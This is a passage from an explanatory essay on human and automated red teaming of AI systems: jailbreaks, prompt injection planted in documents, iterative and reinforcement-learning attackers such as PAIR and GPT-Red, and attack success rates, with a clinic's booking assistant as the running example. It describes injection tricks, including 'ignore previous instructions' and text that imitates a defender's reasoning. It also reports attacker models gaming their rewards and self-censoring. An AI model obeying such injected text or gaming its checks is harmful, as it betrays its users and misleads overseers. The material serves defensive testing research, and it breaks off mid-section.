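# Automated and human red teaming of AI systems: context, scale and the evidence on whether machines can match human judgement

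## What do red teamers of AI systems do, and which parts can be automated?

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail in the ways an adversary or a careless user might. Red teamers of AI systems mostly do this by writing requests, documents or whole conversations that might lead a model to produce something harmful, false or forbidden. They record the results so that the developer can fix any failures. In automated red teaming, software, usually another AI model, writes the attacks, judges the results, or both.

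Red teaming is much older than AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) attributes the term to the US military and the colour to the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the method to computers in the 1980s, when its red teams began to probe classified systems. In computer security today, a red team attacks an organisation's systems, within limits that prevent lasting damage, and sometimes a "blue team" defends them. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes the practice this way and recommends it for AI. Microsoft set up an AI red team the same year.

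Few AI researchers knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Within a year, more than 2,000 volunteers had attacked chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and a US executive order (since rescinded) had defined red teaming as organised testing to find an AI system's weak points, mostly by adversarial methods. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues quote this definition in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024).

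An intruder either gets into a computer network or doesn't, but it's often unclear what "breaking" a language model would mean, as CSET (2025), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, noted after a workshop on AI testing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast from the work of Microsoft's red team: testers can usually reproduce an ordinary security flaw, explain it and rate its severity, whereas people disagree about whether a piece of text is harmful at all. Red teamers still need traditional security skills, because AI products contain plenty of ordinary software. In one video-processing product, the Microsoft team found that an outdated component, with no AI in it, could let an attacker reach internal systems.

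### The vocabulary, with a clinic as the example

Suppose a clinic's website has an AI assistant that patients message to book, move or cancel appointments. The assistant can read the clinic's calendar and referral letters from other doctors. Its instructions forbid it to give medical advice or to discuss one patient with another. Red teamers would call this assistant the *target*, which means the model or product under test.

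A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. For example, a patient who is refused advice about a sore knee might ask again through a story about a fictional doctor. A *prompt injection* is an instruction, placed in material the model reads, that makes the model act against its user's wishes. Someone could add a line of tiny white type to a referral letter, telling the assistant to give this patient the first slot of the day. This can work because language models often fail to separate instructions they should follow from text they should only process. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that prompt injection has become a major worry as companies let AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools, browse the web and act for their users.

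A *scenario* is a test situation with a fixed task, setting and attacker's goal. A *judge* is the person, program or model that decides whether the attack succeeded. A *threat model* is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can control. For the clinic, the attacker might be a patient's former partner who wants to find out when her next appointment is, knows her name and date of birth, and can use only the public chat window.

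An AI system can fail badly without being attacked. For example, a patient might write that her chest has felt tight since this morning and ask to move Tuesday's appointment to Friday, and the assistant might move it without addressing her symptom. Practitioners disagree on whether testing for such accidents counts as red teaming. Microsoft's team includes it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it.

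### How red teaming differs from a benchmark

A benchmark gives every model the same questions and scores the answers the same way, so models are easy to compare. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, report one such comparison for Scale AI, a company that sells testing. On 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks, the leading model with downloadable weights produced violations 44% of the time, and every closed frontier model stayed under 16%. A clinic could learn very little from those figures about whether its AI assistant will notice when a patient mentions chest pain.

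According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, benchmarks measure kinds of harm that people have already defined, while red teaming takes more human effort but can find new kinds and can examine a product in its own setting. Red teaming can also supply material for automated tests. When outside red teamers found gaps in the safeguards of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, the company used their prompts as seeds for automated tests that it could rerun cheaply. CSET stresses that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can never prove that a system has none. A clean result therefore describes only one version of a system, under the conditions that one group of testers tried.

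### Five tasks

Practitioners divide the work differently. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 practitioners in China for *Organization Matters* and found four linked steps: hypothesise risks, design tests, attack, and propose fixes. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has eight phases that are closer to the stages of a break-in. To see what can be automated, it helps to separate producing an output from judging it, which gives five tasks: choosing which risks to look for, building a scenario, finding an input that works, judging the result, and deciding what the finding means for the product.

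Red teamers have to choose which risks to test for. Ahmad and colleagues want each area of testing to start from the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the possible damage and working backwards to how someone could cause it, because the same model carries far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. Someone testing an AI system that handles a clinic's appointments would need to know that the existence of an appointment can be secret, for example if the clinic treats addiction, and that patients mention symptoms while rescheduling. Before any of this, Majumdar and colleagues would ask whether the job needs AI at all. Organisations often test for a much narrower set of risks. One expert told Ren and colleagues that he received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and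 wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would produce them.

**Building a scenario.** The clinic's testers need an invented calendar, invented patients, referral letters and a working copy of the booking tools. They also need a goal for the attacker, such as learning when a particular patient will next attend. A test of the model without the calendar could not reveal that leak. CSET complains that most red teaming exercises examine a model apart from the product around it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) also urges AI red teams to test the non-AI components. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the security company Gray Swan, told Kahn that configuring a test of an agent takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did.

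**Finding an input that works.** The tester asks for the other patient's appointment, gets a refusal, and tries another pretext, another language, or a slower approach over several messages. A single refusal proves little, because a model can answer the same input differently each time. Microsoft's team sent every prompt 50 times when it tested an image generator for gender bias. Repetition also complicates the usual measure, the *attack success rate*. If 3 attempts out of 200 reveal the appointment, the rate is 1.5%, but the attacker has still succeeded in that scenario.

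Software is well suited to trying many variations of an attack. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, can vary a prompt, run known attack strategies and score the replies, and an attacker model can revise its next attempt based on the last reply. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees partly automated the work with ChatGPT alone by having it rewrite single pieces of misinformation into many variants, and his whole team adopted the method.

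**Judging the result.** Suppose someone asks an assistant about a patient, and it replies that it cannot discuss other patients, but that Tuesday at ten is no good because she sees her counsellor then. The reply opens with a refusal and contains no banned word, yet it reveals the day, the time and the kind of care. To catch the leak, a judge has to know what the questioner was after. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI judges worked well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where they turned to experts. Models have improved a great deal since January 2025, so AI judges are probably reliable in more areas now. Oathout and colleagues add that, whoever or whatever the judge is, testers should agree on what counts as a violation before they start. They should also count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure,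 such as when an assistant won't tell a patient the time of her own appointment.

After a red-teaming campaign, someone has to decide what the findings mean and how to respond. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI's staff work out which findings fall under an existing policy. Where none applies, they must write a new one or change how they want the model to behave. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that converses in speech, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, and OpenAI then built safeguards and tests against this. The clinic might respond to its leak by requiring a login, by cutting off the assistant's view of other patients' bookings, or by postponing the launch. The transcript of the attack isn't enough to choose between these, because the choice depends on privacy law, on how many patients would otherwise phone, and on whether a receptionist checks the bookings.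 It also depends on who has the authority to decide. One red teamer told Ren and colleagues that after his team got into the back end of a weather-prediction system, furious managers ordered the attacks to stop.

### Who does the work

Large AI companies employ staff red teamers, who know the systems well. But Gillespie and colleagues point out that many have little training in law, languages or other cultures, and that confidentiality agreements may keep them from raising concerns in public. Outside experts fill some of the gaps. OpenAI recruited more than 50 to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, though mainly from cybersecurity and "trust and safety", the field that polices online content. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents a Microsoft alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts.

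*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these hired professionals from three other groups. Contractors work through outsourcing firms, usually under set guidelines. Crowd workers do small paid tasks online, often with little expertise at first. Anthropic once told several hundred of them to "make the AI behave badly" and had the same people assess the replies. Volunteers take part out of curiosity or because the technology affects them.

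Public contests fall between paid and unpaid work. Gray Swan's contest platform has a community of about 15,000 people, and its October 2026 competition offered $300,000 in prizes. The best performer on the original version was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Fredrikson says that fewer people are both able and willing to attack the strongest models now that the targets are agents.

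These people are good at different tasks. A receptionist with ten years at the clinic's front desk would think of the chest-pain message at once but might never manage a jailbreak. The lawyer from Melbourne might manage a jailbreak without thinking of that message.

### The case for automating it

Zhang and colleagues identify three arguments, one of which is the money and time required. Ahmad and colleagues concede that campaigns with outside experts take a lot of both, and that smaller organisations may be unable to run them at scale.

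Another reason to automate is to test more systems than people can test by hand. By October 2024 Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the growing number and variety of products had made fully manual testing impractical. Human teams also tend to be small. Of the 13 practitioners who told Ren and colleagues their team's size, ten worked in groups of ten or fewer. Zhang and colleagues object that methods built for scale favour attacks that work on many systems over attacks tailored to one.

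The last argument for automation is that it could spare people distressing material. Someone who tests a model for harassment has to think like a harasser and then read the model's responses. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) treats red teamers' mental health as a workplace safety issue. Machines could take over much of the reading, but one of Ren and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that people must first label disturbing content to train the tools that would label it for them.

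Cost and reach matter mostly for finding inputs and judging results, which have to be done far more often than deciding whether to launch the clinic's assistant.

Of the 15 red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed, 11 expected much of automated tools but did not rely on the ones they had, which they called inaccurate or ill-suited to their needs. Bullwinkel and colleagues reserved three tasks for people: ranking risks, designing attacks on whole systems and defining new harms. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully automate judgements about contentious and shifting topics. This evidence comes from interviews, one team's experience and an essay. All of it predates the current generation of models, and none of it compares people with machines on the same task.

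### What "keeping up" would mean

Whether machines can keep up with human red teamers is therefore several questions, and each needs its own evidence.

| Task | A machine keeps up with a skilled person if |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to worry about | it names the harms that matter in this setting, including ones on nobody's list |
| Building a scenario | its test situations resemble real use closely enough for the results to carry over |
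| Finding an input that works | it breaks as many scenarios for the same time, money or number of attempts |
| Judging the result | its verdicts match those of qualified people, on quiet failures as well as blatant ones |
| Deciding what the finding means | the people responsible for the product would stand by its recommendation once they knew the facts |

Attack success rates are the easiest to measure, but they cover only the middle row. Someone has to set the goal before anyone can count successes. For example, an automated tester could extract the appointment in every scenario the clinic gave it without ever sending a message about a tight chest.

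## How does an automated red teamer work?

The simplest automated red teamer sends a list of old attacks to a target and counts the replies that look like failures. GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI announced in July 2026, is at the other extreme. Training it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a production GPT-5 model. The designs in between differ mainly in what they do after an attack fails.

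### The loop they share

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, partly with software and partly through a contest for human red teamers. They describe all of these attackers, the people included, with the same four steps. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores what the target does with them, selects the most promising, and updates whatever will produce the next batch. In pseudocode, with the three things that come from outside the loop at the top:

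```
goal          what the attacker is trying to achieve
threat_model  what the attacker knows, sees and can change,
              and how many tries it gets
judge         the rule for deciding how close a reply came to the goal

attempts = a few starting ideas
repeat until the tries run out:
    candidates = PROPOSE inputs, given goal, threat_model and attempts
    for each candidate:
        if it breaks threat_model:   score = 0
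        otherwise:                   SCORE it with judge(goal, target's reply)
    best = SELECT the highest-scoring candidates
    UPDATE attempts, or the attacker model itself, using best
report every input that the judge counted as a success
```

For the clinic's booking assistant, the goal might be to find out when the patient will next attend. The threat model might be an attack by her former partner, with a limit of perhaps fifty messages. The judge needs a rule for whether the attacker must get the date and time to succeed, or whether a hint that she comes on Tuesdays is enough.

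People put what they know about the setting into those three inputs, and the loop can't correct any mistakes in them. If the threat model mistakenly lets the attacker log in as the patient, the program will soon report as a failure that the assistant gives out her appointments, even though it is supposed to give them to her. A poor judge distorts the search as well as the final count, because its scores also decide what the program tries next. If the judge gives a hint a score of zero, the program abandons the line of questioning that produced it.

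People can delegate part of this work to a model. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how a GPT-4 model generated specific goals within a category such as illicit advice, though a person still had to name the category.

The threat model also determines which methods are possible. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker: those who can inspect the target's internal workings, those who see only the probabilities it gives to its outputs, and those who see only the finished reply. A patient's former partner using a chat window belongs to the third group.

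### Replaying a fixed list

A scanner runs the same loop but skips the update step. It sends prompts from a library, a judge scores the replies, and the run ends. A scan costs little to run, and because the test is the same every time, it is a good way to check that a fixed vulnerability has stayed fixed. However, it is a poor guide to what an attacker could do by changing tactics.

Nasr and colleagues compared a benchmark's stock attacks with attacks that adapt to the defence. They tested two defences against prompt injection, one that marks off the trusted text for the model and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an attacker that searched for new wording succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences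 in the study, although the majority of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

Lists also become less effective over time, possibly because developers end up training on them. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4o four published collections of prompts that they class as human-written, and none drew a harmful reply more than 4% of the time.

A fixed list of goals is a different tool from a fixed list of prompts. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, fixed 510 harmful behaviours and left the method of attack open, so that researchers could compare methods. They define the attack success rate for one behaviour as

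ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where y is the behaviour, xᵢ is one of N attack inputs, f(xᵢ) is the target's reply, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Before this, papers had used at least nine different set-ups. Merely changing how long a reply the target could write moved the rate by up to 30%. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 methods against 33 models and defences and found that no attack worked everywhere and no defence stopped everything. Those targets are long obsolete, but researchers at Microsoft were still using the HarmBench classifier as a judge in 2026.

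### Reading the reply and trying again

The next step up is an attacker model that receives the results of its earlier attempts. PAIR, a method from 2023, is the standard example. The attacker model gets a goal and writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. The attacker model then receives the prompt, reply and score, and writes another prompt. The model never changes during this process, so the information it gathers about the target stays only in its input text and is lost when the run ends.

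Querying a target repeatedly costs time and money, and Diao and colleagues found a way to avoid most of those queries. They had a model write attacks, tried a small batch on six small models, and gave each attack a point for every model that produced something harmful. Then they trained another model to predict this score from the attack's text alone. The first model revises prompts with low predicted scores. Prompts with the top predicted score drew harmful replies from GPT-4o 82% of the time and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44% of the time, though stronger models have since replaced both. Because the revisions are based on predictions about six small models, they don't take into account how the product being tested responds.

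Many methods rewrite "seed" prompts, which are existing harmful requests. Diao and colleagues found that the results stay close in meaning to the seeds, so for AutoRed they gave their prompt-writing model descriptions of invented people instead. I expect this to matter a good deal outside the usual topics, because rewriting seeds that are all about weapons and malware is unlikely to produce a prompt about an addiction clinic's appointment book.

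### Searching with many attempts at once

An attacker that keeps rewriting its last attempt can get stuck, so search methods develop many attempts at once. In an evolutionary search, a model alters or combines the best attacks in a pool, and the program tests the results and discards the weakest. In a tree search, each promising attempt branches into several rewrites, and the program drops the branches that make no progress.

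In Nasr and colleagues' version, one model proposes changes, a critic model gives a numerical score and written comments, and a database stores candidates for the next round to draw on. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, searches for strong attacks of many different kinds, whereas an ordinary search looks only for the strongest.

Attackers who can see inside the target can also calculate which small changes to the text would make a bad reply more likely. The best-known method of this type takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to tune an ending just 20 tokens (word fragments) long. Nasr and colleagues still consider such methods unreliable for language models, because a small change in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. They recommend working with ordinary text.

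### Rewarding success

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. Perez and colleagues introduced the approach in 2022 by training one language model to attack another, rewarding the attacker whenever a classifier rated the target's reply as toxic.

Many recent attackers learn through a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The attacker model writes a group of attacks for the same goal, and a judge gives each a reward r. The training program then works out each attack's "advantage":

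A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the wording of attacks with a positive advantage A more likely and the wording of the others less likely. Suppose 4 attacks out of 16 succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing, so it needs targets that it can beat some but not all of the time.

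In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers like this at Microsoft. Their attacker could send up to five messages and saw each reply before writing its next message. Against GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, the best version achieved 91% of HarmBench's standard text goals, up from 60% before training. A rival method that writes all its messages in advance achieved 84.5%. But the rival did slightly better on goals from the collection used to train both, with 92.5% against 90%, so reading the replies may help most when the goal is unfamiliar.

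An attacker can also be trained for more than one type of harm. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that learned from a wide range of goals, with a model as judge, and improved even at goals absent from its training.

### Agents that choose their methods

Some recent designs put an agent in charge and give it the older methods as tools. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes one that picks from a library of attack techniques and places to plant an instruction, such as a tool's description or a file. Its judge checks the state of the environment, so for the clinic it would look at whether the booking had moved, whatever the assistant claimed to have done. When an attack fails, another judge reads the record and reports why. For example, the target may never have come across the planted text, in which case the attacker should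 move it, or may have read and rejected it, in which case the attacker should rewrite it.

Choosing among methods can save a lot of queries. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports a test with 100 harmful cybersecurity goals. An agent that could use PAIR, five persuasion strategies and repeated sampling reached half of the goals with a limit of 30 queries per goal, while PAIR alone needed 131 to do the same. This was a single comparison against one target.

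A person can also steer the agent while it runs. The system in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) takes requests in plain language and stores earlier attempts, so an operator can ask it to concentrate on places where an attack partly worked. People can therefore influence the update step as well as the three inputs at the top of the loop.

### GPT-Red, step by step

GPT-Red combines reinforcement learning with an agent's tools. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain how they trained it at OpenAI. They started from the weights of GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and set it against a range of OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. They call these targets "defenders". The method is a form of self-play, in which attacker and defenders improve by competing. Imagine that a defender has to read a referral letter and book the patient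 in. One round of training then goes like this:

1. The training program draws an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders. OpenAI made most of its environments out of tasks on which it already trains ordinary models, such as web research, email and coding.
2. The program picks the place where the attack will go, here the letter, and a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address. GPT-Red gets the background that it needs, typically the user's latest message and the letter's original text.
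3. GPT-Red drafts an attack in a file, tries it on the defender, reads the result and edits the file. It continues until it is satisfied or runs out of time. The program keeps only the final version.
4. A mixture of ordinary code and AI models checks that the attack is valid, meaning that it stays within the threat model. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack into the letter and lets the defender carry on from there.
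6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original job. A defender that ignored every letter would be perfectly safe and would earn nothing.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The threat model in step 4 is fairly strict about what can be changed. GPT-Red may alter one tool's response or a few unimportant files, but not files that the defender has good reason to trust, such as the user's own standing instructions. GPT-Red may see more than most outsiders could, sometimes including the defender's entire run and often the probabilities of the defender's words.

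OpenAI also mixed in some of its ordinary training tasks to keep GPT-Red honest and good at following instructions, because an attacker that ignored its operators would be hard to use.

During training, defenders learn to block an attack, its success rate drops, and the attacker has to find another. The early attacks were crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later ones included text that imitates the defender's reasoning, so that the defender continues from it as if it were its own. This type of attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1.

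OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the finished model found working attacks in 84% of the scenarios from a public contest, compared with 13% for people, and that it also successfully attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, meaning those that arrive in the conversation.

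The 0.05% failure rate was measured against the same attacker that GPT-5.6 had trained against. Wallace and colleagues also tested the model on especially strong attacks and on whole settings that they had kept out of its training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. Grading errors explain some of the failures, but we should clearly expect a failure rate above 0.05% against an attacker that uses different methods.

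### Why it pays to try in sequence

Step 3 takes a lot of compute because every trial run uses the defender. Wallace and colleagues tested whether the trial runs justify that compute. They had an attacker model with no special training try to make a GPT-5-series model break its higher-priority instructions. The attacker either wrote N separate attacks from scratch or made N attempts in a row, seeing the result of each. For the same number of queries, it succeeded in more scenarios when it made its attempts in a row, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

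If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Thirty attempts give a 45% chance when p is 2%, but only 3% when p is 0.1%. This suggests that independent attempts soon succeed in the easy scenarios, and that further attempts then add very little. An attacker that reads the replies can raise p as it goes.

Wallace and colleagues show GPT-Red narrowing down a secret four-digit number by asking questions that repeatedly split the remaining possibilities. If each question halves them, finding the number among 10,000 possibilities takes at most 14 questions, whereas guessing one by one would take about 5,000 guesses on average.

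A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long series of replies uses up that limit. GPT-Red partly avoids this problem by writing short programs that test many variants and return a tally.

### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

A developer who gets 200 successful attacks hopes to learn about more than one weakness, but trained attackers tend to produce attacks that are alike. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a target against each other three times. Tava measured variety by converting the attacks for each goal into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then taking the average distance between them. After 24 updates, the average distance in the three runs was 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's, while the attackers' success kept rising.

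Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, then looked for the cause with three more runs:

| Run | Variety after 12 attacker updates | Variety after 24 attacker updates | Attacks that beat the original target after 24 attacker updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target learns too | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Target stays fixed | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Target learns too, attacker learns at half speed | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

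A target that learns delays the narrowing but doesn't prevent it. Tava's main suspected cause is the reward, which depended only on success. The formula for A doesn't account for whether an attack resembles the other fifteen. From the start, successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall, and a new attack that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than one that didn't. Each update therefore favours a slightly narrower set of attacks, and the next update starts from that set.

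By the end of the run with the fixed target, between 80% and 92% of the attacks began with the same four words. Those attacks worked about 60% of the time. Attacks that began differently still worked 47% of the time, but training had almost eliminated them. This is reasonable for an attacker who needs only one attack that works, but a tester loses findings as a result.

The evidence is limited because Tava ran each condition only once, used small models and a single classifier as judge, and did not test a different reward. But Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same thing in their own attackers, which settled on a few ways of framing a request. They tried two standard remedies that make the attacker's choice of words less predictable. One helped slightly and was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy in place. They think the reward has to detect new strategies, not just new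 wording, because an attacker can phrase the same trick in many ways. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) describes one attempt to build variety into the reward by penalising attacks that are too similar.

In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. If one trick beats the only opponent, the attacker gains nothing by keeping a second. OpenAI responded by training the attacker against a variety of defenders. A trick that beats one defender may fail against another with different weaknesses, so an attacker that faces many of them does better by probing each one first. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each against the other eight. Many failed, as expected if the attacker had tailored them to each defender.

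I find this persuasive evidence that the attacks vary from one target to another. It is weaker evidence that they vary against a single target, which is what the clinic would care about, since it has only one assistant. For that, OpenAI relies on its researchers' impression that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse, and it publishes nothing comparable to Tava's measure.

### Attacks that break the rules

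An attacker model that learns from rewards will also find ways to earn them without exposing a real weakness. Some of these ways break the threat model. For example, if a real attacker could only send a letter, an attacker model that can rewrite the output of the clinic's calendar tool will succeed easily without revealing a real weakness. GPT-Red's training therefore includes validity checks. When the attack is an image, the checks also require that the defender can still do its original task, because it can't read a booking date from a letter that the attacker has blotted out.

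Other attacks keep to the threat model but already contain the harmful content they are meant to elicit. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker often answered the harmful question instead of writing a prompt to make the target answer it. They gave a score of zero to messages whose layout suggested this. OpenAI rejects attacks that include the forbidden material and ask the target only for something like a translation, since the user would gain nothing new.

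Attackers also exploit loose wording in the rules. In one of OpenAI's tests, the defender's instructions banned certain symbols, and a program checked for them. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the Chinese characters as a violation, although this isn't a security flaw. Because of tricks like these, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

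Strict rules also keep an automated red teamer from practising some attacks. GPT-Red's threat model lets it change only one tool response, so during training it never splits an attack between two, such as an email and a calendar entry that are harmful only in combination. If a real attacker could change both, someone has to notice and rewrite the threat model.

### Attacker models that refuse

Most capable models have learned to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write an attack looks harmful. If the attacker model refuses or makes only a weak attempt, the target will appear to resist attacks very well, and testers may not realise that the test was flawed. In an extreme case reported by Bullwinkel and colleagues, a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, often recognised the task as adversarial and censored itself, and it achieved 0.5% of HarmBench's goals.

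One way to avoid refusals is to use a model with little or no safety training. Diao and colleagues chose a model partly because it was less likely to refuse, and Nasr and colleagues used one without safety training for their reinforcement learning. Removing the refusals from an ordinary model did not help in one test. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried such a version of another small model, Qwen2.5-14B, in conversations of several messages. They report that it achieved 55% of HarmBench's goals, compared with 60% for the unmodified model. This suggests that making a model of this size more willing to attack does not necessarily make it better at attacking.

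Training on the task itself can supply both. Bullwinkel and colleagues rewarded the Qwen reasoning model for committing to the attack in its reasoning, and its self-censorship faded after about ten training steps. Its success rate with a single message rose to 71%. Such training produces a model that is good at causing harm, which is why OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company and separate from the models it releases. The clinic could benefit from GPT-Red only by building its assistant on a model that OpenAI had trained to resist GPT-Red's attacks.

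### What GPT-Red has practised least

Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training in three areas: attacks over several turns of conversation, attacks using images, and jailbreaks for content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as advice on self-harm or weapons. They built environments for all three. In some, GPT-Red uses an image generator to hide an instruction in a receipt or a web advertisement. In others, it steers an innocent conversation towards a forbidden request. OpenAI plans to expand this training.

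GPT-Red's training would leave important gaps at the clinic. It has been trained mostly on attacks such as a line of text hidden in a referral letter. It has been trained less on scanned letters, on a former partner who tries to get a patient's appointment details over twenty friendly messages, and on a patient in crisis who talks the assistant into discussing methods of self-harm.

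## What context does a tester need, and where do automated tools lose it?

When the clinic's assistant replies that an appointment is on Tuesday at ten, it may be doing its job or revealing private information. That depends on who asked, what they asked earlier, and whether the clinic treats sore knees or addiction. A tester without this context will struggle to choose a worthwhile attack and may not notice when one works.

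A tester needs five kinds of context: the deployment (the product's purpose, its users, and the tools and data it can use), the earlier conversation, the users' language and culture, the rules that define harm, and what a real attacker would want and could control. Automated tools lose each kind in a different way, and some are much easier to restore than others.

### The deployment

Automated tools often send their attacks straight to a model, so they miss any failure that involves the clinic's calendar, referral letters or login page.

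In an Amazon study, *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on seven categories of harm. Privacy had one of the lower attack success rates. They suggest that this is because the attacks were questions about particular people, and the models mostly replied that they had no information about them. The same model might do much worse once a clinic had connected it to a calendar, because it would then have patient information to leak.

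Testers can restore some of this context by building a simulated product. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a report by the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a contest in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. Simple requests and pretexts were enough to get the data when an app's security was weak.

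Bullwinkel and colleagues draw their lessons from over 80 operations that Microsoft's red team has carried out on real products since 2021. They ran no controlled experiment. In one operation, the team first used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. It then planted an instruction that made the product write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. People wrote these prompts by hand. A tool that attacked only the underlying model would have missed this attack, because the functions and the user data were in the product around the model.

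Knowing the deployment also saves effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that attackers disguise requests in unusual encodings, which large models can often read but a small model may not understand at all. Running thousands of encoded attacks against a model that can't read them would produce many failed attacks but tell testers very little.

### The earlier conversation

A reply can look fine on its own but be harmful given the earlier messages. Suppose a patient mentions that she has run out of her heart medication, and five messages later asks to postpone her appointment by a month. If the assistant does so without raising the medication, a judge who reads only the last exchange will see a routine booking and miss the risk that she might go another month without it.

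Many early tools sent one message and judged one reply, so they couldn't find failures that take several exchanges to appear. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that most automated methods still worked this way.

Singhania and colleagues measured how attack success changes as a conversation gets longer. An attacker model reads the conversation so far and writes the next message, for five turns. They count an attack as successful by a given turn if any reply so far was unsafe. In English, the attack success rate against the four larger models was 21% after the first turn and 36% after the fifth, a relative increase of 71%. Some of this increase would have occurred even if the models had ignored the earlier conversation, because five messages give the attacker five chances to get an unsafe reply.

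*Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (2025) explains that an attacker model in a multi-turn conversation must also keep its messages coherent while making progress towards its goal, and that it has many more possible moves than an attacker with a single message. Singhania and colleagues had not yet evaluated how relevant their attacker's messages were to the conversation. Their attacker also couldn't open a new chat after a refusal, as a person probably would. The first reply was a refusal in 29% of conversations, and only about 7% of those went on to succeed, compared with 55% of all conversations.

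This is probably the easiest of the five kinds of context to restore. The tool already has the transcript, so its designers only need to pass that transcript to both the attacker model and the judge.

### Language and culture

Running a full conversation in every language by hand would be slow and expensive, so Singhania and colleagues used machine translation. Their attacker model wrote in English, and software translated its messages into the target language and the replies back into English. Another model judged the English version. The researchers chose this design because they had found that the attacker wrote worse attacks in other languages.

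The table gives the average attack success rate against all six models after five turns:

| Language | Conversations with at least one unsafe reply |
|---|---|
| English | 41% |
| Spanish | 45% |
| French | 48% |
| German | 53% |
| Arabic | 59% |
| Hindi | 66% |
| Japanese | 71% |

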